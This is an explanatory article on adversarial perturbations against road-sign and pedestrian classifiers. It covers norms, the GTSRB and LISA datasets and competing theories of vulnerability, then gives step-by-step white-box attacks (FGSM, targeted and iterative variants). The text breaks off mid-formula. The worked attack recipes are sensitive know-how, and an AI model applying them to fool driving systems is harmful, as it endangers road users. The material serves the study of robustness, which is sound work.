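# Adversarial perturbations against road-sign and pedestrian classifiers, and the white-box attacks that compute them

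## What does an image classifier compute, and what counts as an attack on it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a neural network mislabel it. Much of the research uses road signs and pedestrians, because self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems rely on cameras to recognise both. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that for every network and every image they tried, they could compute a barely visible change that produced a wrong label. In one set of images, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich. They called the altered images "adversarial examples".

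### From pixel values to a label

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each runs from 0 to 255. Researchers usually divide them by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. *DARTS* (2018), a paper on attacks against sign recognition, uses road-sign crops 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high. Each crop has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so we can think of it as one point in a space with 3,072 axes.

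An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one number for each of a fixed set of labels, or classes. It works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds some constants and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces every negative number with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels most of the training images correctly. After that the weights stay fixed, so the same image always produces the same output.

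The numbers that leave the last layer are the logits, one raw score per class. The class with the highest logit is the label. A further step, softmax, turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Here z(i) is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. Researchers, including Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat the results as probabilities, but the formula doesn't guarantee that labels with probability 0.9 are right 90% of the time.

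Suppose a toy network has three classes, Stop, Yield and Speed Limit 45, and produces the logits 5, 3 and 1 for a photograph of a Stop sign. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, so the label is Stop. The logit gap between Stop and Yield is 5 − 3 = 2. If someone alters the photograph so that the logits become 3.9, 4.1 and 1, the gap falls to −0.2 and the label becomes Yield. The probabilities of Stop and Yield are now close (0.44 and 0.54), but the label depends only on which class has the highest probability.

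Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. In the example, the change raises the loss for Stop from −ln 0.87, or about 0.14, to about 0.82. Because the loss rises gradually before the label switches abruptly, an attacker can use it to find small pixel changes that bring a wrong label closer even while the label is still right.

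Since every possible image gets a label, the classifier divides the 3,072-dimensional space into regions, one for each class (a region may have many separate pieces). A decision boundary is the set of images at which two classes tie for the highest logit. An attack on a classifier is a search for a small change to an image that moves it across a boundary.

An image classifier always outputs a label from a fixed list. A network trained on 43 kinds of German road sign will label a photograph of a dog as one of those signs, and the probability may well be high, because softmax makes the probabilities of the listed classes add up to 100% however poorly they fit the image. The network can't output "none of these" unless its designers add such a class and train it on examples. An unexpected label is therefore weak evidence that the image resembles the thing named.

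### The formal definition

Write x for the original image, y for its correct label and C(x) for the label that the network gives. An adversarial perturbation is a list δ of changes, one for each pixel value, that meets three conditions:

- C(x + δ) ≠ y, so the altered image gets a wrong label;
- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, so the size of the change stays within the perturbation limit ε;
- every value of x + δ still lies between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image.

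Some researchers fix ε in advance and look for any δ within that bound that causes a misclassification. Szegedy and colleagues instead looked for the smallest δ that produces a chosen label. Both versions assume that δ doesn't change what the picture shows. If a perturbation repainted a Stop sign as a Yield sign, the label would also change, but the new label would be correct.

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of δ as a single number. Three norms are in common use. The L0 norm is the number of pixels changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. Researchers usually state an L∞ limit in steps of the original 0-to-255 scale. A limit of 8/255 lets every colour value move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. Some papers write the same limit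 as ε = 8.

The choice of norm matters a good deal, as two changes to a 32×32 colour image show:

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour value moves by 8/255 | 1,024 pixels | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 pixel | 1.73 | 1 |

These two perturbations are almost the same size in the L2 norm, but the first is about a thousand times larger in L0 and the second is about thirty times larger in L∞. So a claim that a network resists "small" perturbations has no definite meaning unless it specifies the norm and the limit.

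### Why a norm is only a rough guide to what people notice

A small ε is meant to keep the change from attracting attention, but norms are an imperfect measure of what people notice. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this, though they use all three norms. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of rotating or shifting a picture slightly, which hardly anyone will notice even though nearly every pixel value changes and the norm is large. Erasing a few important edges can be noticeable even though the norm is small.

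Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether pixel p-norms match what people notice. Participants pressed a key to strengthen a change to a photograph one step at a time, and stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. Of 68 participants, 42 passed the attention checks. In one comparison, the researchers altered 288 red values in a photograph of a cat, either scattered at random or gathered around the eyes. The median participant noticed the scattered change at step 62 and the change around the eyes at step 37. At any given step, the two changes alter the same number of values by the same amount, so every pixel p-norm, including L0, L2 and L∞, assigns them the same size and cannot explain why people noticed one so much sooner. Participants could flip back to the original, which someone looking at a sign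 in the street cannot do, so the thresholds probably overstate how alert people are in practice.

Attacks at the same limit can also differ considerably in how visible they are. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), a paper on networks that process both images and text, reports a small user study in which 10 participants saw 40 images from four attack methods, all at ε = 16, and picked the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method and about 30% from each of two others. All 40 images were altered and participants had to pick half, so the average was fixed at 50%. The percentages therefore rank the methods against each other but are weak evidence of how visible any one of them is.

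Perturbations within the commonly used limits generally range from invisible to faintly visible. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, used limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255 and found that people almost always missed the smallest changes and noticed the larger ones with some consistency. For road signs, Hapuarachchi, Dang and Xiong (2025), in *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles*, describe perturbations at 4/255 as barely visible and at 16/255 as slightly visible. It is safer to treat ε as a limit on how much the attacker can change the image than as a guarantee that nobody will see the change.

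### What the attacker wants, and what the attacker knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a specific wrong label chosen in advance, such as Speed Limit 45 for a Stop sign. Targeted attacks are harder, and how much harder depends on the target, so Carlini and Wagner report three cases for each attack: a wrong label picked at random, the wrong label that was easiest to reach, and the one that was hardest. A success rate for the easiest target is not comparable to one for a random target, even on the same network.

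Images that the network already mislabels can also inflate an attack's success rate. If a classifier is right 80% of the time, an untargeted attack "succeeds" on the other 20% without changing a pixel. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore count a success only where the network labels the unaltered sign correctly from the same distance and angle.

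In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects each logit. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the weights, but may be able to send images to the network and read its outputs, or may compute the perturbation on a different network and hope that it also works on the target. Eykholt and colleagues justify assuming full access by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a close copy of a car's network, and that anyone designing a defence should test it against a strong attacker. The second reason seems stronger because it holds even if no one ever extracts a network from a car.

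All of these attacks happen at prediction time, after training has finished. Data poisoning is a different threat, where the attacker tampers with the training images so that the network learns the wrong thing. Hapuarachchi and colleagues study poisoning, so the accuracy losses they report do not measure the attacks described here.

### The two road-sign datasets

Most of the road-sign research uses one of two public collections of photographs. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, or GTSRB, contains 51,840 images in 43 classes. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues made it from about 10 hours of daytime video, recorded from a car in Germany in 2010, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer*. Each image is cropped around a single sign and measures from 15×15 to 222×193 pixels, so researchers rescale the images to one size before training. The images show only about 1,700 physical signs,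 with 30 images of each taken as the car approached. Stallkamp and colleagues put all the images of each sign in either the training data or the test data, so that a network could not score well by memorising particular signs.

The public GTSRB leaderboard of the Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum lists human accuracy at 98.84%, a committee of neural networks at 99.46% and the best entry at 99.71%. The networks in attack papers are often less accurate. One of the two that Eykholt and colleagues attacked classified 95.7% of its GTSRB test images correctly. The researchers had replaced the German Stop signs with American ones because they had no German Stop sign for their physical tests.

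The American collection, the *LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* from the University of California, San Diego, has 7,855 labelled signs of 47 types on 6,610 video frames, some in colour and some in greyscale. The smallest signs measure 6×6 pixels. Researchers usually drop the rare types. Eykholt and colleagues kept the 17 most common, and *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), a paper on sticker attacks, refers to a standard subset of 16. The usual network for this dataset, LISA-CNN, is tiny by current standards. It has three convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and one final layer that combines the results. The version that Eykholt and colleagues trained classified 91% of its test images correctly. A successful attack on LISA-CNN does not by itself show that a commercial driving system would fail, because LISA-CNN is a small research network with only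 16 or 17 possible answers.

### Three kinds of network that recognise pedestrians

GTSRB images are already cropped to individual signs. LISA consists of whole video frames, but its annotations give the position of every sign, so researchers can crop the signs before classifying them. A car on the road has no such annotations and must find the signs first. Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund divide traffic-sign recognition into two stages: detection, which finds the signs, and classification, which works out what each sign means. The same division applies to pedestrians, and three kinds of network are in use.

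A classifier of cropped images takes a rectangle cut from the scene and assigns it one label. If the only labels are "pedestrian" and "background", the classifier can only mistake a pedestrian for background. With more labels, it can mistake a pedestrian for any of the others.

A detector takes the whole street scene and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. The system then discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. A detector can therefore fail in a way that a classifier cannot, by returning no box for a person, and an attacker may aim for this failure. A perturbation that changes the label of a neatly cropped image may have no effect on a detector, which has to search many positions and sizes at once.

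A segmentation network labels every pixel. It computes a full set of logits for each one, so a 2,048 by 1,024 pixel street photograph and a list of 19 classes yield about 40 million logits instead of 19. The output is usually a map with areas marked "road", "car" or "person", and two people standing close together may merge into one area. An attack can partly succeed, for instance by changing the labels on a pedestrian's legs to "road" while the head and shoulders keep the right label. Researchers therefore have to state what share of the pixel labels must change before they count an attack as a success.

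## Why can a change too small to see move the prediction?

Random changes to an image cause far fewer errors than computed ones, even when the random changes are much larger. Szegedy and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard set of 28×28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which equals the whole range from black to white and makes the digits hard for a person to read. A network still labelled 51% of them correctly, when guessing would give about 10%. Computed changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 left none of the digits with the right label.

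Szegedy and colleagues don't say which network scored 51%, but they report the same contrast for a named network with two layers between the pixels and the logits. Computed changes averaging 0.065 made it mislabel every training image. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the images. Even smaller computed changes can be enough for photographs. For the network that labelled everything an ostrich, the average change was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps.

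Any explanation has to account for both results: why certain directions of change are so damaging, and why random noise almost never finds them.

### Many small changes that add up

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts with the simplest kind of classifier, which computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The logit gap between two classes is then a weighted sum as well:

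gap = w(1)·x(1) + w(2)·x(2) + … + w(n)·x(n) + b

Here n is the number of pixel values, and the label changes when the gap falls below zero. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, they reduce the gap most by adding −ε·sign(w), which lowers each value that has a positive weight by ε and raises each value that has a negative weight by ε. Each term then falls by ε·|w(i)|, so the gap falls by ε times the sum of all the |w(i)|. To raise a score instead, the attacker adds ε·sign(w).

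If each value goes up or down by ε at random, some terms raise the gap and others lower it, so they nearly cancel. Suppose all n weights have size 1/√n, with either sign. The computed change then moves the gap by n × ε × 1/√n = ε√n, while the random change typically moves it by only ε (one standard deviation), however many pixels there are.

| Image | Pixel values (n) | Computed change at 8/255 moves the gap by | Random change at 8/255 typically moves it by | ε needed to close a gap of 2 |
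|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 greyscale | 784 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 18/255 |
| 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 1.7 | 0.03 | 9/255 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 12 | 0.03 | 1.3/255 |

The last column uses the gap between Stop and Yield in the previous section's toy network. In each row, the computed change and the random change have identical L0, L2 and L∞ norms, because both move every value by exactly 8/255.

The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the MNIST figures. With 784 pixels, √n is 28, so a computed change of 0.06 per pixel moves the gap by about 1.7. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about 17 times as large, typically moves it by only 1.

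Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, which they trained to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. The calculation above is exact for a linear classifier, so the result shows that linearity is enough to cause the failure. The changes were visible, since 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps. Goodfellow and colleagues chose such a high limit because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

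The cancellation also explains why training on noisy images gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a deeper network on digits with random noise, it mislabelled 86.2% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

### From a weighted sum to a deep network

The non-linear steps in deep networks are often mild. For example, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero is a straight line on either side of zero. As long as a change to the image doesn't push any unit's input across zero, a network built from such units computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The weights are the input gradient, the rates at which the logit changes as each pixel value changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that networks behave this way because engineers choose nearly linear components to make them easier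 to train. An attacker can therefore use the input gradient in place of w, as the fast gradient sign method does.

The argument only works if the logits follow a nearly straight line over the distance an attack covers. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 along the attack direction and plotted all ten logits, and the curves were visibly made of straight pieces. Carlini and Wagner blended 1,000 test images step by step into their attacked versions, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and found a correlation above 0.9 between the position on the path and the target logit. This shows that the logit rises steadily along the path, but it could still bend a good deal. For example, the curve y = x² between 0 and 1 has a correlation of 0.97 with x.

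Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, tested the linear approximation more directly. They used the gradient at each original MNIST test image to predict how large a change would alter its label, then measured the change it actually took. The predictions were close for images that needed only a small change and less accurate for the others, so the approximation works best for the smallest perturbations, which are the ones that most need explaining.

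Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that high dimension is the cause. In the linear approximation, the size of the change needed is a fraction:

ε needed = (logit gap) / (rate at which the gap closes as ε grows)

Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a classifier's scores change so quickly as the pixels change. Cubuk and colleagues emphasise the gap between the top two scores, which they found to be tiny for many images. They saw the same pattern in linear classifiers, in deep networks and even in a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, attacks that changed each pixel value by at most ε = 0.2/255 lowered the accuracy of every network they tested by 10 to 25 percentage points. That limit is a fifth of one step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, so rounding would erase the change when the image was saved.

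Small gaps explain well which images fail first. They don't explain why images with larger gaps also fail after a change of a few steps, which requires a high rate. Cubuk and colleagues themselves suggest that a different mechanism may operate at larger limits. The two accounts seem merely to describe different parts of the same fraction, the gap divided by the rate.

### Does a larger image make the attack easier?

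Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that the shift can grow in proportion to n. This holds only if the average weight stays the same size as the image grows, and in practice it shrinks. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that engineers start training with random weights whose typical size falls as 1/√n, to keep signal strength steady from layer to layer. The summed size of n such weights grows as √n, as in the table above. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the shift grows at this rate in untrained networks across a wide range of common designs, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged.

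The proof doesn't cover trained networks, but experiments do. CIFAR-10 photographs were enlarged from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and separate networks were trained for each size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size, but vulnerability grew with the square root of the number of pixels. Training on perturbed images weakened this growth and eventually removed it, though by then accuracy had started to fall.

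Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reached the opposite result. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28×28 to 200×200 pixels and trained a linear classifier at each size. Making the classifier mislabel 99% of the test digits took an average change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, although the larger images had more than 50 times as many pixels. They argue that extra pixels increase the classifier's score as well as the shift the perturbation causes in it, so the ratio between them stays constant.

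The two results are compatible. If every pixel becomes four identical copies, a linear classifier can give each copy a quarter of the old weight. The score and the sum of the |w(i)| stay the same, so the attacker gains nothing. But there is no particular reason to expect a deep network that starts from random weights of size 1/√n to end up with such an arrangement unless its training rewards it. On this reading, larger images are a risk because of how people build and train networks, not out of mathematical necessity.

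Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, so it is an artificial test. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank real photographs of 256×256 pixels and found much the same growth. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and pictures from ten image generators, each to four sizes between 64×64 and 400×400. They then trained 192 networks, some with defences, and measured the mean squared change needed for attacks to succeed on 90% of the images each network had labelled correctly.

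The linear argument predicts that this quantity will fall 39-fold if weights shrink as 1/√n and logit gaps stay the same, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about 6-fold on food and more than 20-fold on the generated pictures. The spread was wider among undefended networks. For ResNet-50, a standard design, it fell about 8-fold on food and 130-fold on the generated pictures. The direction agrees with the linear argument, but the amount depends heavily on the task, so √n is at best a rough guide for real images.

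### Boundaries that lie close to the images

Goodfellow and colleagues found that wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε. This is strong evidence, at least along the attack direction, against an explanation that Szegedy and colleagues had suggested before the linear argument, in which adversarial images form rare, isolated "pockets". They compared the images to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a randomly chosen real number is almost never rational. If this were right, an attack would have to land on a very precise spot, and pushing a little further in the same direction could easily restore the right label.

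Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, describe an experiment in which random noise rarely changed the label of an ordinary image but often changed the label of an attacked one. The wrong regions could be narrow from side to side, or the attack could equally have pushed the images only just across a boundary, so that a small random change was enough to push them back.

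Tanay and Griffin offer a more detailed alternative. They first show that linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100×100 images, with random noise in the left half and a right half that was either all black or all white. A linear classifier with 10,000 inputs separated the classes perfectly and gave almost no weight to the noisy half. It had no adversarial examples, because an attacker had to turn the whole right half grey to reach the decision boundary, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

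"A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples" argues that a tiny change can move the prediction because the classifier's decision boundary is tilted. Photographs fill only a thin sheet within the space of all possible images, because neighbouring pixels tend to match and most combinations of pixel values look like static. Training constrains the boundary only on that sheet. Away from it, the boundary can tilt until it lies very close to the data, with no loss of accuracy.

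An example with two pixels shows how this works. Suppose the first pixel is 0.2 in class A and 0.8 in class B, while the second always lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and has nothing to do with the class. A classifier that checks whether the first pixel exceeds 0.5 makes no mistakes, and an attacker has to change that pixel by more than 0.3. Now take a classifier that computes

(first pixel − 0.5) + 20 × (second pixel − 0.5)

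and chooses B if the result is positive. It makes no mistakes either, because the second pixel contributes at most 0.2 in either direction and the first contributes 0.3. But if a class B image has a second pixel of 0.5, lowering that pixel by slightly more than 0.015, or about 4/255, changes the label to A.

The tilted classifier is still linear, so Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic applies to it. Tilting also explains where the harmful weights come from. They multiply patterns that hardly vary in the training images, so training does little to keep them small. Unlike the linear argument, the tilting account implies that penalising large weights should reduce vulnerability by straightening the boundary. Tanay and Griffin confirmed this for linear classifiers. Small changes could fool a classifier trained with a weak penalty, which fitted its training data too closely, but a strong penalty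 nearly removed the effect. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends the idea to deep networks with the conjecture that training on perturbed images removes the tilt. In its experiments, stronger training of this kind brought the attacked images closer to the sheet of natural images, as the conjecture implies.

In deep networks, however, overfitting can't be the whole cause. Mickisch and colleagues estimated the distance from images to the nearest decision boundary after every pass through the training data, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing pictures. The distance rose sharply after the first pass and then shrank, for both training and test images. It kept shrinking while the error on test images was still falling, whereas overfitting should make that error rise. Training on perturbed images largely prevented the decline, which suggests that the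 networks could have kept their boundaries further from the images.

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) emphasize how many directions lead off the sheet. If images vary in only a few hundred ways within a space of 150,528 dimensions, nearly every direction leads to places that training didn't cover. They also prove that, in their geometric model, increasing robustness under one norm can reduce robustness under another. The linear argument doesn't predict this trade-off, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw little sign of it in their CIFAR-10 networks, where training against L2 attacks also protected against L∞ attacks and vice versa. The proof may matter more for perturbations larger than the ones they tested, which were too small to see.

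Shamir and Melamed (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, describe how the boundary might get so close to the images. Early in training, it moves quickly towards the sheet of images and clings to it. It then slowly forms shallow dimples, bending just far enough to put each training image on the correct side. The shortest way across is therefore a tiny step off the sheet, which looks like noise rather than the target class. The linear argument doesn't offer a comparable explanation of why perturbations look like noise, and in Tanay and Griffin's linear classifiers they looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. Mickisch and colleagues' measurements only partly fit the dimpled model. The long decline in distance to the boundary looks like clinging, but the jump away from the boundary after the first pass does not. Under a rival theory, the noise-like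 patterns carry real information about the target class.

### Proofs from high-dimensional geometry

In all the explanations so far, the vulnerability comes from the classifier. Other results suggest that any classifier would be vulnerable, because of a property of high-dimensional spaces called concentration of measure. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of the surface lies within 0.04 of any given equator. More generally, if a region covers a reasonable share of such a space, almost every point lies close to it.

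In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied classes that lie on two concentric spheres. They proved that the average distance to the nearest mislabelled point has an upper limit, which depends on the error rate but not on the type of network. Even when the error rate is very low, most points must lie close to a mislabelled one. The networks they trained came near this limit.

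Unlike the linear argument, the theory ties robustness to accuracy. If photographs behaved like the spheres and networks stayed near the limit, the distance should grow as the error rate falls. Mickisch and colleagues saw the distance shrink as the error rate fell. This suggests that something else keeps the distances short in image networks, though it doesn't contradict the proof, which sets only a maximum distance and applies only to spheres.

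Shafahi and colleagues proved a result with weaker assumptions, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues restate. Suppose that a class is spread over the cube of all possible images, that its probability density never exceeds U, and that the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to that class. Then the probability that an image from the class is already mislabelled, or can be mislabelled by a change with an L2 norm of at most ε, is at least

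1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

If the images filled the cube evenly, U would be 1, and a change with an L2 norm of 1 would be enough for 99.3% of them. A change of that size, spread across a 224×224 colour image, alters each value by less than one step. Fawzi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for images that a smooth generative model produces from many random numbers.

Real photographs are far from evenly spread through the cube. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated how much of the cube each class occupies by fitting a box around its images. For the vegetable seeds at 32×32 pixels, their average figure implies a U of at least 10^1000. With a U that large, the formula gives a probability far below zero, so it can't show whether adversarial examples exist. The estimate relies on rotated, cropped and filtered copies to make up for a shortage of photographs, so the exact figure is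 unreliable, but only an enormous correction would make the bound informative. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes from the sphere results that geometry is "likely not by itself" the explanation.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had argued more bluntly against blaming the data. They reasoned that neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises, so sharper images should be easier to classify, and a classifier that becomes more fragile has something wrong with it. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class occupies a share of the space that shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, and the measurements meet that condition. But the condition isn't sufficient, because the classes must also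 lie far enough apart, and nobody has found a practical way to measure that for real photographs.

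## How are perturbations computed from the weights within a fixed limit?

An attacker who holds a network's weights can treat the attack as a maximisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it like this:

maximise L(x + δ, y) over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

L(x, y) is the cross-entropy loss for image x and correct label y, so the attacker looks for the change within the limit that makes the correct label least probable. Raising the loss does not always change the label the network chooses. If the correct label has a probability above one half (a loss below ln 2, about 0.69), the network still chooses it. With 43 classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 1/43, so a loss above ln 43, about 3.8, guarantees a wrong label. Between these two values, the result depends on how the other classes share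 the remaining probability.

The loss of a deep network has many peaks, so attackers can rarely be sure of finding the highest one. The standard methods calculate whether to increase or decrease each pixel's value to raise the loss, make that change, and usually repeat. Other attacks, such as DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, instead search for the smallest change that alters the label.

### The same backward pass, with the weights held fixed

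Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss while the images stay fixed. This requires computing how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation does this by starting at the loss and working back through the layers, multiplying rates of change together. One backward pass gives the rate for every weight. If the pass continues to the input, it also gives the rate for every pixel value, which is called the input gradient. An attack uses this gradient to change the pixels in a way that raises the loss, while the weights stay fixed.

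A network with four pixels and two classes is small enough to work through by hand. Take the pixels x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) and two hidden units:

a = ReLU(2x1 − x2 + x3 − 2x4)

b = ReLU(−x1 + 2x2 − 2x3 + x4 + 1)

ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Let a be the logit for Stop, the correct label, and b the logit for Speed Limit. Then a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, so the label is Stop with a logit gap of 0.2. The probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and the loss is 0.60. The backward pass has three stages:

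1. At the logits, the rate is the probability minus 1 for the correct class, and simply the probability for a wrong class. This gives −0.45 for Stop and +0.45 for Speed Limit.
2. Both hidden units are above zero, so the rates pass through ReLU unchanged. A unit below zero would pass nothing back.
3. At each pixel, the software multiplies these rates by the connecting weights and adds them up. For the first pixel this is −0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × (−1) = −1.35. The full input gradient is (−1.35, 1.35, −1.35, 1.35).

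For training, the third stage would multiply by the pixel values instead. The rate for the weight from the first pixel to Stop is −0.45 × 0.6 = −0.27, so training would increase that weight.

The gradient of the logit gap is (3, −3, 3, −3), which points in the opposite direction to the gradient of the loss. Moving each pixel by 0.02 in the direction that shrinks the gap gives the image (0.58, 0.42, 0.48, 0.32). The Stop logit is now 0.58 and the Speed Limit logit is 0.62, so the label flips. The gap started at 0.2 and fell by 0.02 × 12 = 0.24, so any limit above 0.2/12, or about 0.017, would have been enough. If each pixel had moved up or down by 0.02 at random, only one of the 16 possible combinations would have flipped the label.

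### How much each wrong class counts

With more than two classes, the gradient of the loss combines several logit gaps. Substituting the softmax formula into the loss gives

L = −z(y) + ln[exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(K))]

Write ∇z(k) for the list of rates at which the logit of class k changes with each pixel value. Differentiating L gives −∇z(y) plus the sum of p(k)·∇z(k) over all classes. Because the probabilities add up to 1, we can move ∇z(y) inside the sum, where the term for y itself cancels:

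∇L = sum over all wrong classes k of p(k) · [∇z(k) − ∇z(y)]

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the correct class and class k, and it is weighted by the current probability of class k. In the earlier photograph of a Stop sign, with logits 5, 3 and 1, Yield has a weight of 0.12 and Speed Limit 45 has a weight of 0.02, so an untargeted attack starts by moving mostly towards Yield. The probabilities change with the image, so a class that becomes more probable gets a larger weight at the next calculation.

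Mixing the classes can waste some of the allowed change. Two wrong classes may need opposite changes to the same pixel, and if they are equally probable, their contributions can cancel, even though moving towards either one alone would have helped. Goodfellow and colleagues describe a related problem in linear classifiers with several classes, where usually no single perturbation lines up with every class's weights.

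The formula also shows why the size of the gradient is a poor guide to how far to move. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 99.99%, the weights of all the wrong classes add up to only 0.0001, so the gradient is tiny even where a modest change would flip the label. Its direction remains useful as long as the computer doesn't round the gradient to zero.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

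The fast gradient sign method, usually shortened to FGSM, applies the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues to the loss, with the input gradient in place of the weights:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

In practice the attacker:

1. runs the image through the network and calculates the loss for the correct label;
2. runs one backward pass to get the input gradient;
3. replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, according to its sign;
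4. multiplies by ε, adds the result to the image and cuts off any value below 0 or above 1.

In the four-pixel example, FGSM at ε = 0.02 produces the same change as above. The linear approximation predicts a loss increase of 0.108, and the actual increase is 0.115. The difference comes from softmax, since the logit gap changes linearly here.

Leaving out the sign function gives a different attack. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) print the formula without it in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which documents a widely shared collection of attack code. Taken literally, that version would move each pixel in the example by 0.027, which exceeds the limit of 0.02, and would barely change an image that the network classified with near certainty.

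FGSM needs only one backward pass per image and is often enough to fool a network with no defence. At ε = 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues made a linear digit classifier mislabel 99.9% of the MNIST test images. They also made a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 mislabel 87% of the altered photographs, with an average probability of 97% on its wrong labels. The limit for CIFAR-10 was 0.1, but they had rescaled the pixel values to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so this does not mean 0.1 of the range from black to white. GoogLeNet, a much larger network, changed its label for one ImageNet photograph after a perturbation the size of a single step in 8-bit pixel values.

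### Choosing the wrong label

The same calculation works for a targeted attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the one-step form, where t is the label that the attacker wants:

x' = x − ε · sign(∇L(x, t))

The loss now refers to the target, and the minus sign means that the attacker lowers it. In terms of logits, the direction of the attack is

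−∇L(x, t) = sum over all classes k other than t of p(k) · [∇z(t) − ∇z(k)]

The current label has the highest probability, so it gets the largest weight. If the attacker wants the earlier photograph classified as Speed Limit 45, the gap between that label and Stop has a weight of 0.87, and the gap between it and Yield has a weight of 0.12. A targeted attack therefore starts by raising the target mainly relative to the current label.

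Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, 2016) used the class to which the classifier gave the lowest probability as the target. Many of the 1,000 ImageNet classes are similar, so an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Targeting the least likely class produces larger mistakes, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

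### Many small steps

The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the same paper, repeats FGSM with a smaller step size α and recalculates the gradient each time:

x(0) = x

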